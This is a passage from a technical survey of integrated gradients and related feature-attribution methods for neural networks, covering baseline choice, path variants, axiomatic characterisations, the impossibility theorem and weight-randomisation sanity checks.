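One way to avoid this blindness is to use a baseline that differs from the input at every pixel. Sturmfels and colleagues construct one by moving each pixel to the permitted value farthest from its own, so dark pixels become white and bright ones black. This produces a high-contrast negative of the photograph, which still contains much of the original information and so can hardly represent its absence.

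A baseline made by blurring the photograph lacks its fine detail but keeps its broad areas of colour. This matches an intuitive idea of missing information, but pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change when blurred, so they get little attribution, and the map will mostly highlight edges and texture. The inside of a smooth red balloon would get almost no attribution, even if the classifier depends on its colour.

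A mean baseline sets each feature to its average over the data. This suits blood sugar better than a zero baseline, because a level of 0 is then far from the baseline. But if a patient's blood sugar is average, it gets an attribution of zero. Yes-or-no features also get a baseline such as 0.3, a value no patient has.

The choice between a zero baseline and a mean baseline also comes up inside networks. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on using IG to measure how features in one layer affect those in the next, considers both. The mean causes a problem when attributions have to add up across several layers, because a layer's average output usually differs from its output for an average input. The post acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose between the two.

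A baseline of random pixels isn't blind to any one colour, but some of its pixels will happen to be close to the photograph's values, and those positions will get too little attribution. Averaging the attributions over many random baselines removes the resulting speckle. The photograph is then compared with a distribution of baselines instead of a single one, and someone has to choose that distribution.

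### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw the baselines from the data. Their method, expected gradients, is

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [∂F/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)]

where x′ is a random example from the dataset and α is a random number between 0 and 1. There is no need to compute a full IG map for every baseline. Each draw picks one example and one point on the line from it to the input, so k draws cost k gradient calls. The attributions add up to F(x) minus the average score over the dataset, apart from sampling error.

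Suppose half the data is at (0, 0) and half at (1, 0). For the saturated function at (2, 1), x₁ gets an attribution of 2, the average of 4 and 0, and x₂ gets 1. The attributions sum to 3, which is the score of 5 minus the average baseline score of 2.

Erion and colleagues tested how many baselines to draw, using a synthetic dataset of 1,000 examples. They compared smaller samples with the result of using all 1,000 as baselines, and the attributions had settled by 100 to 200 baselines. Hesse and colleagues used expected gradients during training, in a penalty that encourages the model to rely on few features. Models trained with more baseline samples predicted better. With more than 32 samples, they slightly outperformed bias-free networks whose penalty used gradient-times-input, which needs only one gradient call.

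Expected gradients can still give zero attribution to a feature the model uses. For a linear model, it gives wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the feature's mean in the data, as IG does from a mean baseline. A feature at its mean therefore gets zero, because the contributions from baselines above it cancel those from baselines below. In a nonlinear model, the cancellation is usually partial.

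Expected gradients can also overstate a feature's importance. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often does this for irrelevant background. The formula makes this plausible. A patch of sky differs from what most other photographs have in the same place, so its pixel values change a lot along the path from nearly every sampled baseline, and any nonzero gradient along that path counts toward the patch's attribution.

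### The constant-shift test

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues tested how much attributions depend on the encoding of the input. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0. They kept the same weights and changed only the first layer's biases.

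The two networks are equivalent. If the shift is m and a first-layer unit has weights w and bias b, its new bias is b − w·m, and its sum for the shifted input is

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

This is the same as before, so every later layer also computes the same values. Both networks had 98.3% accuracy and identical gradients.

Gradient-times-input gave different maps for the two networks because it multiplies the same gradient by different pixel values. IG with a baseline of zeros also gave different maps, because zero means black in the first network and white in the second. IG gives zero attribution to pixels that equal the baseline, so it leaves out the background in the first network and the brightest parts of the digit in the second.

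IG gave identical maps for the two networks when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset. That value is 0 in the first network and −1 in the second, so the baseline is black in both. This baseline gives matching maps only if every pixel shifts by the same amount. When the shift was a checkerboard pattern, the checkerboard appeared in the IG maps from both baselines. Shifts can also be used to manipulate maps deliberately. For one digit, Kindermans and colleagues constructed a shift so that gradient-times-input would reproduce a hand-drawn cat.

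The same thing happens with the saturated function if we replace x₁ with u = x₁ + 10, which makes the function 4·min(u − 10, 1) + x₂. The input (2, 1) becomes (12, 1) and still scores 5. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients now attributes 44 to u, because the first term rises from −40 at u = 0 to 4 at u = 12. If we shift the baseline along with the data, to (10, 0), u gets 4 again.

This holds for any fixed shift m, including a checkerboard. If the input and the baseline both move by m, the difference between them stays the same. Every point on the line between them also moves by m, and the adjusted network has the same gradient there as before. The test therefore shows a problem with describing baselines by their numbers, such as "all zeros" or "the lowest pixel value", instead of by what those numbers represent. It doesn't reveal a flaw in the IG formula. Gradient-times-input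 is more vulnerable to these shifts because it has no baseline that the user can move.

The plain gradient passes this test but fails a similar one. If we record a sum of money in cents instead of euros, its gradient becomes 100 times smaller, although the model's predictions are the same. IG doesn't change, because the distance between baseline and input becomes 100 times larger.

### What the path decides

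IG also depends on the path between baseline and input. Take the function x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). If we raise x₁ to 2 first, the score stays at 0, so x₁ gets no credit. Raising x₂ to 3 then lifts the score to 6, and x₂ gets all the credit. If we raise x₂ first, x₁ gets all the credit instead. The straight line raises both together and gives 3 to each.

All three routes are complete because the fundamental theorem of calculus applies along any smooth or piecewise smooth path. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the simplest path and treats inputs with interchangeable roles alike, reasons that don't depend on how the network behaves along the line.

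The line can pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, which is fairly harmless. The midpoint between two photographs, as in expected gradients, is two overlaid images. The midpoint between a zero embedding and a word's embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. Training doesn't necessarily make a network behave sensibly at these points, but IG gives the gradients there the same weight as those at the real input.

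Points near the baseline often contribute most of the attribution. When Sturmfels and colleagues plotted Inception V4's output along the line, it rose quickly at small values of α and then hardly changed, so most of the attribution came from very dark versions of the photograph. A commenter on the Apollo Research post objects to IG for a similar reason: they see no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. The usual reply is that the score rises near the baseline, so explaining the rise requires including those points.

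Speckle can come from stretches of the path where the score is flat. Suppose three pixels each brighten by 0.1 in one step, and the score's slopes with respect to them are 2, −1 and −1. The score doesn't change, but IG adds 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 to the map. If these terms don't average out over the remaining steps, they leave noise. A completeness check won't detect this noise, because the terms cancel in the total.

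### Repairs that change the path

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) introduces Guided IG, which avoids large gradients where it can. At each step it moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients towards their final values and leaves the others for later. In the paper's example, a photograph of a flower pot, the Guided IG map has less noise outside the pot than the IG map. Guided IG is slower than IG because each step depends on the gradients from the last one, so a computer can't process the steps together.

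*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the noise arises because a straight path adds broad shapes and fine texture at the same rate, and networks can react erratically to fine texture. The method uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the photograph and the baseline into simple patterns ranked by size. The path then adds the largest patterns first. An overlap setting controls how strictly the path follows this order, and at the maximum setting the path becomes a straight line again.

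The method remains complete, but a pixel that equals its baseline value can now get a nonzero attribution. The first few patterns only roughly approximate the photograph, so they can briefly brighten a pixel that is black at both ends of the path.

Kim and colleagues tested three networks on each of three image datasets. Their main score is higher when the network's confidence rises quickly as the map's top pixels appear and falls quickly as they disappear. Spectral IG came first in seven of the nine combinations. With the ResNet18 network on ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.34, against 0.16 for plain IG, and took about 16% longer to run. Kim and colleagues caution that an optimal ordering of patterns doesn't guarantee a faithful map. In a small trial on text, the method came close to plain IG's performance only when the overlap setting was large, so the benefit seems specific to images.

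### Repairs that change how credit is divided

Other variants keep the straight line but divide each step's credit differently. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) describes several methods as dividing the score change at each step among the dimensions, using weights that add up to 1. In an earlier method, IDGI (Important Direction Gradient Integration), the weights are proportional to the squared gradients. The paper's own method, ERIG, divides the squared gradients by a temperature and applies a softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly.

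Suppose four pixels each brighten by 0.1 in one step, and the score rises by 0.2:

| Slope at the pixel | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.200 | 0.100 | −0.100 | 0 |
| IDGI | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0 |
| ERIG, temperature 3 | 0.100 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.026 |

Neither alternative adds anything to the map when the score doesn't change, so perfectly flat stretches add no noise. But both give the third pixel positive credit, although brightening it lowers the score. ERIG even credits the fourth pixel, which has no effect. Neither method multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so a pixel that is black at both ends can also get credit. This removes the blindness to such pixels, but it does so by crediting them for a change they played no part in.

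The completeness check also stops working. The changes in the score over all the steps always add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the gap is zero even with two steps. Users have to judge convergence another way, for example by increasing the number of steps and comparing the maps.

Myana and colleagues tested six networks on ImageNet photographs. On measures that use only the ranking of pixels, ERIG beat the next-best method by an average of 0.44%, which is practically a tie. Its maps matched the outlines of objects about 28% better and were about 55 times more stable when the photograph changed slightly.

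The stability figure needs some care because two of the three measures use the absolute size of the change in the map, which favours methods that spread small amounts of credit over many pixels. The third divides by the size of the map itself, and on that measure ERIG beat the next-best method by a factor of 1.4 to 13. Even this advantage partly follows from the method's design, since a very high temperature would produce an almost uniform map that hardly changes with the photograph. Myana and colleagues themselves warn that stability and low noise don't guarantee a faithful explanation.

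### Weighting the path towards the input

In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average IG over many baselines on the line from the original baseline to the input. They prove that this is the same as computing IG once with a weight on each gradient. If the baselines are spread evenly, the weight is α, the fraction of the way from the original baseline to the input, so gradients near the original baseline get little weight and those near the input get almost full weight. The method takes no more computation than ordinary IG.

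They also prove that if the gradients contain independent random noise, this weighting reduces the variance of the attributions to a third. Simulations with artificial noise on three functions of three variables gave variance ratios of about 0.34. They did not test the method on a trained network.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the weighting also shrinks the attributions. For a linear model, it halves every attribution. Dividing ordinary IG by 2 would do the same and would reduce the variance to a quarter. With the weighting, the noise grows by about 15% relative to the size of the attribution.

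The weighting also brings back part of the saturation problem. For the saturated function at (2, 1), x₁ gets 1 instead of 4, because the score rises steeply with x₁ only on the first half of the line, where the weights are small. x₂ gets 0.5 instead of 1. Ordinary completeness fails, because the attributions sum to 1.5, which is the score of 5 minus the average score of 3.5 along the line.

### Comparing the variants

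Most of this evidence comes from people testing their own methods, and results for the same method vary between papers. One common test is to remove pixels in order of attribution and measure how fast the network's confidence falls. On ImageNet photographs, Kim and colleagues found that Guided IG did better than plain IG on this test for all three of their networks, while Myana and colleagues found that it did worse for all six of theirs. The two teams used different networks and removal procedures, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

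How the variants rank also depends on the measure. For all six networks that Myana and colleagues tested, IDGI beat plain IG on pixel removal, but its maps overlapped less with the outlines of the objects. Neither the Spectral IG paper nor the ERIG paper compares the two methods directly. For now, how a variant handles flat stretches, negative slopes and pixels at the baseline value is a better guide to choosing one than its published ranking.

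## What proofs establish about these methods

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to proofs because they could not think of an experiment that would show why an attribution map scored badly on a test. The cause could be the attribution method, the model, or the unnatural inputs that the test creates. They relied instead on a list of desired properties, called axioms, which led them to IG. A proof can settle whether a method satisfies an axiom. It is harder to tell whether satisfying the axiom makes the attributions useful, and some later proofs suggest that it often doesn't.

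### Six axioms

| Axiom | Test | Gradient | Gradient-times-input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and the scores differ, that feature's attribution is not zero. | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the score gets zero. | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Implementation invariance | Rewriting the network without changing any output leaves the attributions unchanged. | Passes | Passes | Passes |
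| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. | Fails | Fails, except in special cases such as ReLU networks without biases | Passes |
| Symmetry | Two features that the model treats interchangeably get equal attributions if their values and their baselines are equal. | Passes | Passes | Passes |

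The sensitivity axiom requires that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. The gradient measures sensitivity in another sense, as the output's response to a small change in the input. Both the gradient and gradient-times-input fail the axiom because the gradient can be zero where the output has saturated. The gradient also fails completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the two outputs. It fails even for a linear model, where it returns only the weights.

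All three methods satisfy the other four axioms, so only sensitivity and completeness favour IG, and both refer to a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness requires a baseline, using a model that outputs the same nonzero number c for every input. By the dummy axiom every attribution is zero, so the attributions can't add up to c.

IG's guarantees also require a stronger condition than the 2017 paper stated, which assumed only that the score is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough for completeness. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so IG's attributions would total 0 even though the score rises by 1. They prove completeness for functions with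 bounded slopes, if the function also has a gradient at almost every point of the path.

Common networks have bounded slopes, but the path can still run along a corner, where the gradient is undefined. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two inputs are always equal, so max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line, but software still returns one. If the software sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, computing the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives x₂ an attribution of 1 and x₁ an attribution of 0, while computing it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ reverses them. IG therefore breaks both symmetry and implementation invariance in practice here, though exact ties along a whole line should be rare.

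### The claim that IG is unique

Path methods generalize IG by allowing any route from baseline to input, not only a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues' argument for IG had gaps in both of its steps. The first step claimed that only path methods satisfy dummy, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness. The second claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

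The first step used a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004 about sharing the cost of a joint project. In that setting, extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. However, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) observe in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that raising an input to a neural network can lower the score. Attributions must therefore be allowed to be negative, which also allows paths that double back.

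For example, suppose the path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 0) runs in straight lines through (0, 1) and then (1, 1). For the function x₁x₂, this path gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of −1. These add up to the correct change of zero, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But x₂ gets negative credit even though it ends where it started and raising either input never lowers the score in this range. No average of one-way paths, on which each input only rises or only falls, could produce this result. Friedman's theorem covers only one-way paths, so the claim is false.

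The same detour also breaks the sensitivity axiom. For x₁(1 − x₂), the score rises from 0 to 1 because x₁ changed, but x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. The 2017 paper said that completeness implies sensitivity. Lundstrom and colleagues explain that this holds for IG and other one-way path methods, which always give zero to an input that equals its baseline, but not for attribution methods in general.

They repair the first step by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if moving any input from its baseline towards its actual value never lowers the score. With this axiom, the methods that qualify are the weighted averages of one-way path methods.

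The second step fails because symmetry applies only when two inputs have equal values and equal baselines. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, their path gives attributions of about 3.17 and 2.83, whereas IG gives 3 and 3. Both pairs add up to 6, and the symmetry axiom applies to neither because the input values differ. Lerma and Lucas concede that their path is artificial and see no reason to prefer it to the straight line.

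Guided IG is a less artificial example. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it also preserves symmetry, although its path bends to avoid large gradients. But because its path depends on the model, it generally does not satisfy linearity.

### Four repaired characterisations

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove four sets of conditions that do single out IG:

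| Conditions | The distinctive condition in plain words |
|---|---|
| A single one-way path, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change its attribution. |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | If the score depends only on the sum of the inputs, attributions from a zero baseline are proportional to the inputs. |
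| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | If one input's slope never exceeds another's between baseline and input, its attribution per unit of change doesn't either. |
| A rule for products of powers, plus continuity | From a zero baseline, x₁²x₂ gives two thirds of the credit to x₁ and one third to x₂. |

To cover ReLU networks, the third set also needs either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that doesn't use derivatives. The fourth covers smooth functions. It approximates a function with polynomials, uses the rule to divide the credit for each term, and requires the attributions to converge as the approximation improves.

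These theorems are sound, but anyone who rejects a theorem's distinctive condition has no reason to accept its conclusion. Proportionality makes sense for investors who put money into a common fund and share a payout that depends on the total. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for a machine-learning model. They doubt there is a single best attribution method, and suggest using the distinctive conditions to decide where IG is appropriate. None of the four sets of conditions determines which baseline to use.

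Apollo Research proposes another condition for use inside networks. If we rotate a layer's coordinates so that one axis points along the layer's current activation, that axis should get all the credit, because the activation is zero along the others. This is reasonable for a hidden layer, where no set of axes is special, but less so for pixels or blood tests, which people want to interpret one at a time. The argument also starts from the 2017 claim about path methods, so it depends on the same missing axiom.

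A commenter on the post rejects completeness and doubts that any sensible method can satisfy it. The reply is that numbers without a bound of this kind would hardly count as attributions. Neither side offers a proof, and it's hard to see what one could show, since they disagree about what an attribution is for.

### IG and Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Applying them to a model involves switching the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values. Each input's Shapley value is the change in score when it switches, averaged over all possible orders.

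With a fixed baseline, Shapley values satisfy all six axioms in the table above, but they can differ sharply from IG. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0) and a score of 1:

- **IG:** x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line, so the slope is 1 in x₁ and 0 in x₂. The attributions are 1 and 0.
- **Shapley values:** whichever input switches first leaves the score at 0, and the second raises it to 1. Each input comes second in one of the two orders, so the attributions are ½ and ½.

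Both answers are defensible. At (1, 3), x₁ limits the score, and small changes to x₂ don't affect it. But IG gives x₂ no credit, even though removing it would reduce the score to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

Shapley values are more stable when the two inputs are nearly equal. At (1, 1.01), IG gives all the credit to x₁, and at (1.01, 1) it gives all of it to x₂, while Shapley values stay at ½ each. Lundstrom and colleagues show that IG can be hypersensitive to the input in this way for a common class of functions. But Shapley values take a lot of computation, because the number of orders grows as n!, and a 100 by 100 image has 10,000 pixels. They also require running the network on mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in its training data.

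The four repaired characterisations exclude Shapley values, but they don't settle the dispute. The first requires a single path, whereas Shapley values average over many. Someone who thinks min should attribute ½ to each input will reject that requirement.

### The impossibility theorem

The axioms also leave open what a user can conclude from an attribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat this question as a hypothesis test in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A user wants to know how a model behaves when one feature changes by up to δ from its current value. The user must choose between two candidate behaviours, such as "the score rises with the feature" and "the score falls with the feature", using only the attributions and possibly a coin toss.

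Two rates measure how well a decision rule does. They are the probability of choosing the first behaviour when it is the true one and the probability of choosing the second when that is the true one, each taken as the worst case over all models in some class. A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 on each, and one who always chooses the first behaviour gets 1 and 0. The two rates add up to 1 for any guess made without the attributions, so a useful rule's rates must add up to more than 1.

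The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary on both sides of its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user asks about.
2. The class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

Under these assumptions, the two rates cannot add up to more than 1 for any attribution method that is complete and linear, including IG and Shapley values. No decision rule based on these methods' attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing, whichever two behaviours the user wants to tell apart.

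Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by constructing models. They start with the desired behaviour near the input and add a straight piece that extends towards the baseline. By choosing the slope of that piece, they can give the model any score at the baseline, and therefore any attribution. They can therefore build two models that behave differently near the input but have identical attributions, so a user who sees only the attributions cannot tell the models apart.

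Three functions of a single feature show how this works. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2:

| Function | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | IG | Slope at 2 | Score at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

With one feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, which is 1 in every row. But raising the feature to 2.5 raises the first score, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. If a user who sees an attribution of 1 concludes with probability h that the score rises with the feature, the user is right about x/2 with probability h and about min(x, 3 − x) with probability 1 − h, so the two probabilities add up to 1 for any h.

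An attribution of zero can also mislead, because the output may still be sensitive to the input. The function x(2 − x) equals 0 at both 0 and 2, so IG with a baseline of 0 gives the input 2 an attribution of 0, even though the slope there is −2. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem shows that this conclusion needs further support.

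*Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that completeness rules out one possible fix, a local version of the dummy axiom that gives a feature zero whenever small changes to it have no effect. For the function min(x, 1) at x = 2, the local axiom requires an attribution of 0, but completeness requires 1.

Plain gradients do better on questions about very small changes. They distinguish all three functions in the table, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that they can reliably detect whether a score responds to a feature when the changes are small enough, though how small depends on the model. For changes of a fixed size, a rich class of models also contains functions whose gradients are misleading, such as one that is flat at 2 and rises steeply from 2.01. Gradients can therefore tell only some pairs of behaviours apart, but complete and linear methods are not guaranteed to tell any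 pair apart.

The theorem concerns what users can infer from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as IG does. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Their description better fits *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a separate result about ranking correlated features.

### From the worst case to typical models

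The main theorem is a worst-case result showing that misleading models exist within a rich class, but not that training produces them. A network trained on real data might be smooth enough for a positive attribution to be a good guide to the slope.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that, under a condition on the baseline distribution, a complete and linear attribution has the opposite sign from the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. Their proof gives a higher minimum, about 28.6%.

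This result is less general than it appears, because the proof also depends on an unstated assumption that the baseline averages zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, which meets the stated condition, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. IG's usual baseline of zero doesn't meet the stated condition, but the same calculation works for it. The attribution is a − 1 and the slope is na − 1, so the signs disagree when a lies between 1/n and 1. That happens about 15% of the time for n = 2 and 21% for n = 3. Even this very simple family therefore produces misleading signs quite often, but the rate depends heavily on the baseline.

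They also ran experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables covering wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, proteins in *E. coli* and the ages of abalone. The other three were the image collections MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained 10 networks on each dataset from different random starts. Average test accuracy ranged from 80% to 100% on the seven classification tasks, and the abalone networks, which predict a number, had a mean squared error of 4.5.

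They then drew 20 test examples per dataset and asked, for individual features, whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output responds to the feature unusually strongly, meaning more than in 80% of comparable cases. To find the true answers, they ran the network on 20 copies of each example, changing the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They tried to predict these answers from the attributions, using 40 different cut-offs. For images, they treated each pixel as a feature and sampled 10 pixels.

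IG and SHAP, a package that approximates Shapley values, performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Three local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets: the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. Results were similar for ranges of changes from 1% to 50%. Bilodeau and colleagues present the results as curves, without a summary score for each method.

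IG probably did poorly on the first question partly because they took a larger attribution as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. But IG reverses the sign of the average slope when the feature is below its baseline. One of their two baselines for tables was the mean of the data. With that baseline, IG gives every below-average value a negative attribution in a linear model with a positive weight, even though raising the value would raise the score. Their other baseline, the minimum of each feature, avoids this problem and generally did better. Dividing IG by the difference between the feature and its baseline would have been a fairer test.

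The plain gradient also failed on the image data, so those results don't show a weakness specific to complete methods. Changing one pixel slightly probably has such a small and irregular effect on the output that no method could predict it well. The strongest evidence against IG therefore comes from the tabular data, where local methods sometimes succeeded at the same task.

### What survives the objections

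A defender of IG can also reply that it is meant to measure contribution, not local slope. The score does rise by 1 from the baseline for all three functions in the table. The theorem doesn't conflict with this, because its first assumption puts at least part of the baseline outside the range of changes in question.

The proofs show that when an attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, those properties alone don't support predictions about what would happen if an input changed. People often make such predictions anyway, for example by concluding that a higher income would further help a loan application because a high income contributed positively to the decision. That conclusion needs separate evidence, such as evidence that the model is close to linear between the baseline and the input.

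Some of this evidence requires no extra computation, because the last gradient in the IG sum is the gradient at the input. Software that keeps it can report the local slope next to the attribution. When the two point in opposite directions, as they do for min(x, 3 − x), the user at least knows that the function bends somewhere between the baseline and the input.

For a larger change, the direct solution is to run the model on the changed input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this and calculate how many runs are necessary to find out whether a model responds to a feature at all. Suppose that the feature can move by up to δ, that we want to detect a response of at least ε, and that the score never changes faster than L per unit. If we try n random values, the chance of detecting a response is

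1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs detect a response about 92% of the time.

The number of model runs needed rises steeply when several features may act together. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of detection. That estimate is optimistic because the formula assumes that the response isn't at the edge of the range. If the model responds only when all ten pixels are near their upper limits, random sampling could need about a thousand times as many runs. Random sampling therefore works well for testing one or two suspected features, but someone has to choose those features first.

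## Tests that change the model or the input and watch the attribution

Proofs don't tell us how attributions behave in trained networks, and experiments can't check them directly because nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph. Experimenters can instead compare the maps from before and after a change to the network or the input. A map that explains the network should change when they destroy what the network has learned, but stay roughly the same when they make a change that shouldn't matter, such as adding noise too faint to see. It is hard to judge how much change to expect, and most disputes about these tests are about that.

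### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a map for an image using a trained network, replaced learned weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. In "cascading" randomisation, they started with the layer that outputs the logits and worked down towards the input until no learned weights remained. They also randomised single layers and left the rest of the network intact.

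The tests scrambled Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on the MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing.

The comparison of maps used Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. This correlation was calculated once with signed attributions and once with absolute values. For photographs, the comparison also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch, and a measure based on histograms of gradients (HOG), which compares the directions of edges. Gradient maps compared with random noise scored close to zero on all of these measures, so a score near zero is expected by chance.

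The plain gradient changed substantially, and so did GradCAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients and sums them. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives during the backward pass, hardly changed at any stage in any of the networks. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps, also hardly changed. In a separate example, Adebayo and colleagues took a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray and replaced all its weights with random ones. The guided backpropagation maps before and after were almost indistinguishable.

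In a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible in both the gradient-times-input and IG maps after several stages of scrambling the model's weights. The rank correlation with the original maps remained high for absolute values, but for signed values it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers lost their learned weights.

### Scrambling the labels

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether maps depend on the relationship between images and labels in the training data. They randomly permuted the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained networks on the permuted labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%. These networks could only memorise the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' maps for test images with those of networks trained on the true labels.

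| Method | Scrambled weights | Scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but most of the digit still gets positive attribution |
| Gradient-times-input and IG | Signs become unrelated, but the outline stays | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |

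A changed map is weak evidence in the label test, because two networks trained on the same true labels from different random starts can also give different maps. Comparing two such networks would show how much maps can differ when the labels stay the same. An unchanged map is more informative, because a method that gives the same map for a network that learned to recognise digits and one that memorised random labels can't explain how the first network recognises digits.

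### Why the products still look like the input

Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, and scrambling the network changes only the gradient. Suppose the pixel values are x, and two unrelated networks have gradients u and v that vary independently from pixel to pixel and average zero. The signed maps xu and xv are then uncorrelated. But the covariance of their absolute values is

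E|u| · E|v| · Var(|x|)

where E is the average over pixels and Var the variance. This is positive unless all pixels have the same absolute value. Both maps are faint where the image is dark and strong where it is bright, so they look alike even though the networks have nothing in common. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers, and found that the image dominated the product, especially when most of its pixels were zero.

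IG behaves the same way because it multiplies an average gradient by the difference between input and baseline. In their theoretical discussion, Adebayo and colleagues give IG for a linear model as (x − x′)·w/2. The factor of ½ is a mistake that breaks completeness. With it, the attributions in the earlier investment example would add up to 925 instead of 1,850. Their conclusion doesn't depend on the mistake, since halving every attribution doesn't change the map's pattern.

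Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, a short reply to an earlier workshop paper on the same tests, showed how much the scoring matters. About 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, and IG from a black baseline gives all of them zero for any network. Once the signs are gone, these shared zeros sit together at the bottom of both rankings. If a fraction p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated, the rank correlation for a large image works out at

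3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

For p = 0.8 this is 0.98, which agrees with the value of nearly 1 in the workshop paper. So the correlation can be almost perfect without any similarity in the pixels that the networks could have treated differently.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values dropped sharply after they scrambled the output layer, and levelled off at about 0.4. They multiplied the same kind of image by pairs of random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image too. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with every pixel counted. They tested only IG on MNIST, and said they were not showing that the method is trustworthy.

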